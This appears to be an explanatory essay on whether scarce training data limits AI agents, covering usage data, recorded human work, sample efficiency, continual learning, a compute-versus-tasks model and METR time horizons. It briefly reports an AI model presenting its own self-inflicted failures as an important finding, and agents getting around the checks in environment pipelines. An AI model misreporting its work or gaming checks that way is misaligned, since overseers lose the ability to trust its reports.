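A difference of 1 percentage point in acceptance rate between two samples is twice the standard error when each sample has 15,000 suggestions. For a difference of 0.1 points, each sample needs 1.5 million. A product that shows 10,000 suggestions a day would take 300 days to collect both of the larger samples. Cursor handles about 33 million requests every two hours, although not all of them lead to a suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes open-source software for the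 same accept-or-reject cycle, so small developers can get the method more easily than they can get the users.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect says that large developers benefit from tuning their models to their own products. As a product like Claude Code becomes popular, its developer also has less reason to make the model work well in competing products. Prime Intellect sells training tools to companies that want to tune their own models.

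Cursor's results suggest that a smaller company with many users can keep up with larger ones in one field. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. In another comparison, Composer 2.5 cost 44 cents per task and Opus 4.7 cost $4.14. These results don't come from usage data alone, because Cursor started from an open model by Moonshot and also trained in simulated environments.

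Even a provider with many users may not have the right to train on their work. Companies often buy AI services under terms that forbid it, since their files can contain trade secrets and customers' personal details. Removing names doesn't always make a file anonymous, because the content of a contract or a piece of code can reveal whose it is. So providers may be unable to use the records that are missing from public data, such as those from a month-end close.

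### Recording people at work

Developers can also collect work that people did without an agent. In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI was asking contractors, partly through Handshake, for real work from their past and current jobs. Contractors supply the original request and the finished product. Hills's *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples* reports that OpenAI wants the files to evaluate agents, while Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that it also wants them for training. OpenAI gave contractors a tool for removing private and proprietary data, but contractors still have to judge what is confidential in files that may belong to a former employer.

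These samples leave out the steps between the request and the result, which Meta tried to record. In April 2026, the company began installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. According to an internal memo, Meta's models struggled with basics such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), said that models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. He also said that Meta would not use the recordings to assess employees and had safeguards for sensitive content. In a separate memo, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents do most of the work and people direct and review them. Meta was then planning to lay off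 10% of its workforce.

Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to end the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their own replacements. In June, Meta let them pause recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. It suspended the programme later that month, after an engineer found that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations.

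Meta says that participation will be optional if the programme returns. It has not said whether it trained any models on the recordings, so the episode provides no evidence of how useful they are. Keystrokes show how someone did a job, but often not why they did it that way or whether the result was right. A developer would still have to work out the task instruction and build a grader before using the recordings for RL.

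### How much less data people need

A new employee can learn a job without thousands of practice tasks, and children learn to speak from far less language than models do. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, the total by age 18 is

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as many. For younger children, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives an estimate of 50 to 200 million words by age 13.

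People may also get better at learning as they go. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed vocabulary records for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In the model that fitted best, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age t as

t^κ

If every word a child heard counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would rise by a factor of 1.25 between 24 and 30 months. The estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3, and even the lowest implies about an elevenfold rise over those six months. For small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the equivalent of κ stayed near 1. Parents provided the children's records, and the analysis does not identify what causes the acceleration.

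Critics object that such comparisons are unfair. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent almost two decades learning about objects, motion and other people. The essay describes an experiment in which people finished a simple video game in less than 2 minutes, but took more than 20 minutes when researchers disguised the objects so that players couldn't recognise them. Evolution may also have given people a head start, and children get far more information through their senses than through words.

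The podcast essay replies that the human genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is too small to contain the equivalent of a trained model. People born blind or deaf receive much less sensory data but are just as intelligent. A trained programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another language, while a trained model still needs a great deal of data for each new skill. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who commented on the critics' essay, adds that no known algorithm could train on 18 years of videos, books and games and then learn to drive in 30 hours.

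The basic scaling law suggests that the brain's larger size explains only a small part of the gap. The brain has about 150 trillion connections, and larger models do need less data. For Chinchilla, the penalties for limited size and limited text were 0.0815 and 0.0752. A model of unlimited size would have no size penalty, so it could reach the same loss with a text penalty of 0.1567, which would take about a seventh as much text. The law describes only standard training, however, and other methods can do better. EfficientZero V2, a system that learns how a game works and plans its moves, beat the average human score on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play. It still did badly at games that require long exploration, and it used extra computation to learn more from each move.

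The objections probably explain much of the difference in driving and video games, but not all of the difference in text. Inefficient training can make commercial sense when a developer pays for it once and uses the result in billions of sessions. It makes much less sense for teaching a model one company's procedures, because few people will ever ask about them.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning means improving through experience without losing earlier abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes each round of learning as an update

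(θₙ, sₙ) → (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁)

based on new experience. As before, θ is the model's parameters, while s is everything the agent stores outside them, such as notes and instructions. An agent can learn by changing either one.

Changing θ is expensive and risky. Training a neural network on something new can overwrite what it learned before, a problem known since 1989 and called catastrophic forgetting. According to *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026), retraining after every session would cost too much, and training on a few recent interactions damages a model's general abilities. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reports that RL seems to cause less forgetting than training on other people's examples, because the model learns from its own attempts and changes less. Cursor's five-hour cycle avoids some of these problems by combining reactions from many users and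 testing each version before release, but it does not teach the model one user's job from a few corrections.

Changing s takes less compute and is easier to undo. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies coding agents that write down a skill after feedback and look it up later, while the model stays the same. The agent has to decide which tasks each skill applies to, since a note that helps with one kind of bug can mislead it on another. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) finds that stored experience saves agents from repeating exploration but can lead them to skip checks that the current task needs. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

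If continual learning worked well, developers would need far fewer prepared tasks for each new workplace. At $200 to $2,000 each, 500 tasks cost $100,000 to $1 million. A developer can justify that expense for software that millions of people use, but rarely for one firm's way of approving invoices. An agent that learned from a few corrections could pick up the firm's process from its staff, as a new employee does, and the agent's notes could stay inside the company.

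Developers would still need broad training to produce a model that can learn so quickly, and they would need test tasks to check that each update had not broken something else. Companies would also have to be more careful about what they tell their agents. One mistaken correction has little effect among Cursor's billions of tokens, but an agent that learns from a single example could repeat the mistake in every later job.

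## Whether data scarcity will slow agents or change which ones are built

Training an agent with RL takes compute and good tasks. Developers have been expanding compute quickly, while founders of companies that build tasks report trouble producing more of them without losing quality. If the supply of tasks falls behind, the effect on progress depends on how well extra compute can make up for the shortage.

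### A model with two inputs

Let C be the compute a developer spends on RL and T the number of good tasks, with both set to 1 today. A standard formula from economics combines them into Y, the effective amount of training:

Y = (½C^ρ + ½T^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The constant σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. As σ approaches 0, the inputs become strict complements, like left and right shoes, and Y approaches the smaller of C and T. As σ approaches 1, Y approaches √(CT).

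If C and T both grow tenfold, Y also grows tenfold, whatever the value of σ. The table shows what happens if compute grows tenfold and the tasks stay the same. It converts Y into time using a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* in 2025. He counts a fourfold gain in effective compute as about half a year of progress, so a tenfold gain counts as about ten months.

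| Elasticity σ | Y after a tenfold rise in compute | Progress gained | Y with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1 | None | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 months | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 4.3 months | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 5.0 months | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 6.3 months | No limit |

The formula gives tasks and compute a weight of one half each, which assumes that 1% more tasks is now worth as much as 1% more compute. That may overrate tasks. If developers could buy as much as they wanted of both inputs, they would keep buying until each input's weight equalled its share of their spending. Greenblatt thought a developer might reasonably spend 5% of its budget on environments. With a weight of 5% for tasks and σ = 0.5, tenfold compute would raise Y to 6.9, worth about eight months. But developers cannot easily buy more good tasks at today's prices, so the weight for tasks should probably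 be higher than their share of spending.

Scaling laws give some evidence about σ, because they have the same form as this formula. When two terms of a loss shrink as powers of their inputs with the same exponent a, the elasticity between the inputs is

σ = 1 / (1 + a)

In the basic scaling law, both exponents are about 0.36, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) between model size and text is about 0.74. The formula that He and colleagues fitted to agent training has exponents of 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts at each task, which puts σ between 0.79 and 0.90. Because σ is below 1, more attempts can replace some missing tasks, but only up to a limit. These estimates come from small models and leave out the interaction between tasks and environments.

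T also shrinks as the model outgrows its tasks, so developers have to keep adding harder ones to hold it steady. They can raise T by spending part of their compute on generating tasks. If generation tripled T while C grew tenfold, Y would reach 4.6 at σ = 0.5, compared with 1.8 if T stayed fixed. A modest increase in good tasks can therefore matter more than the exact value of σ, provided the new tasks are as good as the old ones.

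### Positions on a data limit

Some experts think scarcity is already slowing the field. Stanford University's AI100 project, which asks a panel to assess AI every five years, published its third report in November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the 12 panellists concluded that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that frontier compute costs too much. They expect the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. According to a commentary by Data Stewards, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also raises the possibility of "peak data", with the same range of exhaustion dates as Epoch AI's forecast.

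The case that scarce text will limit progress is strong, because larger models cannot fully make up for missing text. The case is weaker for agents, since the leading developers have moved much of their compute to RL. The panel expects progress to come from models that spend more time reasoning, but models also learn to do this largely through RL, which increases the demand for training tasks.

Ege Erdil and his colleagues at Mechanize think task quality is the limit. They argue that cheap methods produce many similar tasks that give weak signals about what the agent did well. Agents' attempts were also getting about five times longer each year, so a poor task wasted more and more compute. Erdil and his colleagues expect future tasks to include running a mock online shop and debugging large systems under realistic load. In terms of the model, they believe that σ is low and that mass-producing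 tasks adds little to T.

Mechanize, which sells expert-built tasks, predicted that developers would move away from generated ones. But the K2 Team generated about three quarters of the agent trajectories in K2-Horizon's later training stages. The K2 Team is only one open developer, though, and the largest companies do not disclose their mix. Poor results from faulty tasks support Mechanize's view of quality, but they do not show that only full-time specialists can build good tasks.

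Greenblatt expects better environments to sustain AI progress without causing a sudden jump. Many people had told him that early RL used poor environments, and that AI would improve suddenly once developers obtained good ones. He replied that developers had been improving their environments all along, so the existing trend already included those gains, along with many other advances that looked like breakthroughs to the people working on them. If developers stopped finding such improvements, progress would slow.

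He also thought developers could afford far more environments, since $1 billion would buy a million at $1,000 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. He estimated that the compute for training on one hard software task costs $10 to $1,000, which is lower than Mechanize's estimate but still enough to justify spending a lot on each task. He added that methods for making environments may carry over to later models less well than other algorithmic advances do.

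The most optimistic argument is that AI can make its own data. If a model can build good environments, more compute produces more tasks, so T grows along with C and the value of σ hardly matters. Greenblatt took this possibility seriously because models that improve their own training data could speed up progress much as automated research could. But he expected the effect to build gradually, because models would help people build environments long before they could do it alone. His rough guess was that models could build them alone once they had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person 24 hours, and he expected them to reach that level in about three years.

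Forecasts of very fast progress depend on something like this, even when they do not discuss data. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), predicted that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Its main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, from which the forecasters derived a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

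Lifland and colleagues list methods that extrapolate trends in research judgement, in how much AI speeds up staff, and in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. Their earlier forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used effective compute, the speed-up in coding, and revenue. None of these methods has a separate term for training data, so a shortage would change the forecasts only after it had slowed one of the trends. The forecasts therefore implicitly assume that developers will keep finding data at least as well as they have so far. Faster research could help them do so for work that a computer can check, but it would help less with work whose results take months to appear.

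### What agents' measured abilities did

If a shortage of data were slowing agents, some measure of their abilities should have levelled off. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Experts first do the tasks so that METR can time them. METR then fits a curve to each model's results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. With t for the human time and h for the horizon, the curve has the form

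p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, p is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h × 4^(−1/β).

| Model | Date of the figure | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2025 | About 1.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

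The figures for the two Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Ajeya Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. The work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a report by The Information, which Faisal (2026) cites in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. If the report is right, the result would be near the top of Cotra's range.

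Horizons have also been growing faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal's figure for November 2026 is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. According to the first forecast of a text shortage, high-quality text would run out in mid-2024, but horizons grew faster after that date than before it. Greenblatt expected steady progress without a jump, and that has held up fairly well, although it is unclear from the trend how much of the growth came from better environments.

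The measurements are less precise than the table suggests. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's expanded test take a person eight hours or more, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable until it added longer tasks in November (METR, 2026). The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This unevenness cannot explain the growth in the table, because o3 was already well past 30 minutes.

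Growth in time horizons may still slow. The anonymous summary in *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of compute. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since a 3.6-month doubling time is still about tenfold a year. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, the share of compute used for post-training and RL at Anthropic and OpenAI rose elevenfold between early 2024 and late 2026, to 55%. That share can't double again, so later growth will have to rely more on total compute, better methods and better tasks.

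Progress has been slower than the fastest forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had moved at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. They expected growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow, and they explained the gap without appealing to a data shortage.

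### Work that is harder to check

Time horizons mostly measure performance on software tasks that a program can score. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended work. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

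Epoch AI found a similar divide when it tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet, but every piece of work would have needed revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or learning a style from examples. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

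Hong and colleagues had removed one task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The following month, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's general benchmark index. Benchmarks evidently don't measure everything this work requires.

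The gap may be much larger inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. For September 2026, the benchmarks imply an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes.

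Ramez Naam converted scores on a general index into METR horizons instead of using METR's direct measurements, so an error in the conversion would change the ratios. He also responds to objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies and that some internal tasks may be impossible. But even a tenfold error would leave a large gap.

His figures also help assess whether models can build their own environments. The benchmark estimate suggests that models passed Greenblatt's 24-hour threshold within about a year of his making the forecast, two years earlier than he predicted, but the internal estimates suggest they are still far short of it. Current pipelines fall in between, since agents build thousands of environments but people design the checks and repair the pipeline when agents get around them.

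### Comparing software, office work, science and robotics

If the supply of tasks determines which agents improve, progress should be fastest on work that people already record, that a computer can repeat from the same starting point, and whose results are easy to check.

| Kind of work | Records | Repeating the work | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Code, changes and discussions, many of them public | Cheap, in a container | Automated tests, which often have faults |
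| Office work | Many files, mostly private, with few reasons recorded | Requires copies of the applications and files | Easy for calculations, hard for advice |
| Laboratory science | Published results, but few failures | Slow and expensive | Often takes another experiment |
| Robotics | Few until companies began collecting them | Cheap in simulation, slow with real objects | Requires a real robot in the end |

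Results roughly follow this order. The week-long time horizons are in software. In office work, Stanford HAI reports scores of 60% to 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, fields where a mistake in one case out of ten can be costly. These scores and time horizons use different scales, so the comparison is loose. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) attempts a common scale that includes self-driving and computer use, but the data for many of these fields is less reliable than the data for software.

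The variety of available environments may add to software's lead. Epoch AI notes that coding environments often contain just one task each, whereas a copy of Excel can support hundreds. This makes office tasks cheaper to add, but He and colleagues found that adding new environments improves an agent more than adding tasks to existing ones. Developers can draw on thousands of GitHub repositories, and few companies will build that many office applications.

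Mathematics helps separate the three conditions. Mathematicians publish proofs but rarely their failed attempts, so records of how they work are as sparse as in other sciences. But a computer can check many answers and restart a problem freely. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reports that the model set a record of 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks. On the equivalent software index it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. For RL, easy checking therefore seems to matter more than records of how people work.

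AI research is the science closest to software because its experiments run on computers. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an internal Anthropic index in which Claude led 26% of measured model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still set the tasks and supervised the work. Benaich suggests that learning to choose experiments may require records of the failures, alternatives and decisions that papers leave out. Laboratories could start keeping these records, but they would accumulate only as fast as the research is done.

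The order does not prove that data causes the differences. AI companies employ many programmers, understand software well and can sell coding agents easily, so they would probably have concentrated on software even if every field had equally good records. The weak results on open-ended research tasks are stronger evidence that data matters, because AI companies have a strong incentive to automate their own research and would pay well for tasks that could train agents to do it.

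Developers can also improve an agent without new training data. Benaich describes a study in which better tools, context and feedback raised an open model's success rate on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 52.5% to 65.5% without changing its parameters. The gain is large, but it comes from software, where good feedback is easiest to provide.

### Robot data and simulation

Robots had no equivalent of the web to learn from. Many companies collect demonstrations by having people steer robots remotely, which takes operators' time and wears out the machines. Benaich reports that the robotics company Skild trained its S1 model on 100,000 hours of data. Using Epoch AI's rough equivalence of 30 text tokens for a second of video, that is

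100,000 × 3,600 × 30 ≈ 11 billion tokens

or about a three-thousandth of the text DeepSeek used for its larger V4 model. A hundred robots working eight hours a day could record 100,000 hours in 125 days. At the same rate, matching DeepSeek's total would take them about 1,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 robots would still need about ten.

The comparison may exaggerate the shortage, because robots may not need as much data as language models. S1 carried out unfamiliar tasks after seeing a video demonstration, with no further training, and scored 66% on Skild's measure of successful steps. A model trained on the same data with the same compute, but instructed in words, scored 9%, so most of the difference must come from how people told the robots what to do. Skild also found that performance on unfamiliar tasks rose with more pretraining data. Skild reported these results itself, and Benaich invests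 in robotics companies.

Simulation can turn compute into robot tasks. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses an IEEE Spectrum article on research by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and their collaborators. The researchers had coding agents build simulations and write the reward functions, with no human demonstrations. To train a robot arm to drop a syringe into a disposal box, an agent can create dozens of boxes of different shapes and rewrite the reward when the arm fails. Better coding agents can therefore help robots even while records of robots at work remain scarce.

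A robot trained in simulation learns the simulator's physics. If the simulator models friction, loose gears or sensor noise inaccurately, the robot can score well in simulation and fail in the real world, much as a coding agent can pass a weak test with incorrect code. Andrew O'Shei therefore expects the bottleneck to shift from collecting data to testing robots on hardware.

Hardware tests take time that more chips cannot shorten. To measure a success rate of about 66% with a standard error of one percentage point, a company needs

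0.66 × 0.34 / 0.01² ≈ 2,200 trials

If each trial takes two minutes, one robot needs about 75 hours to test one version of one task. More robots can share the trials, but each costs money and needs someone to reset the objects. In the two-input model, simulation increases the number of tasks, while the supply of trustworthy graders grows slowly.

### Who can pay for the missing tasks

Where records of a job are poor, developers can still buy training tasks if enough people will use the agent. A thousand tasks at $2,000 each cost $2 per user if the agent has a million users, but $1,000 per user if it does a job that only 2,000 people have. Data scarcity is therefore likely to favour agents for common jobs, even when a rarer job would be no harder to learn.

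Generating tasks for about a dollar each changes this calculation only if the developer already has a reliable grader. For a rare job with clear rules, such as converting files between two old formats, one specialist might write a grader that works for thousands of generated tasks. If the job depends on judgement, specialists would have to assess many results themselves, which would keep the cost per task high. Agents could avoid much of this expense by learning on the job, but they cannot yet learn that way reliably.
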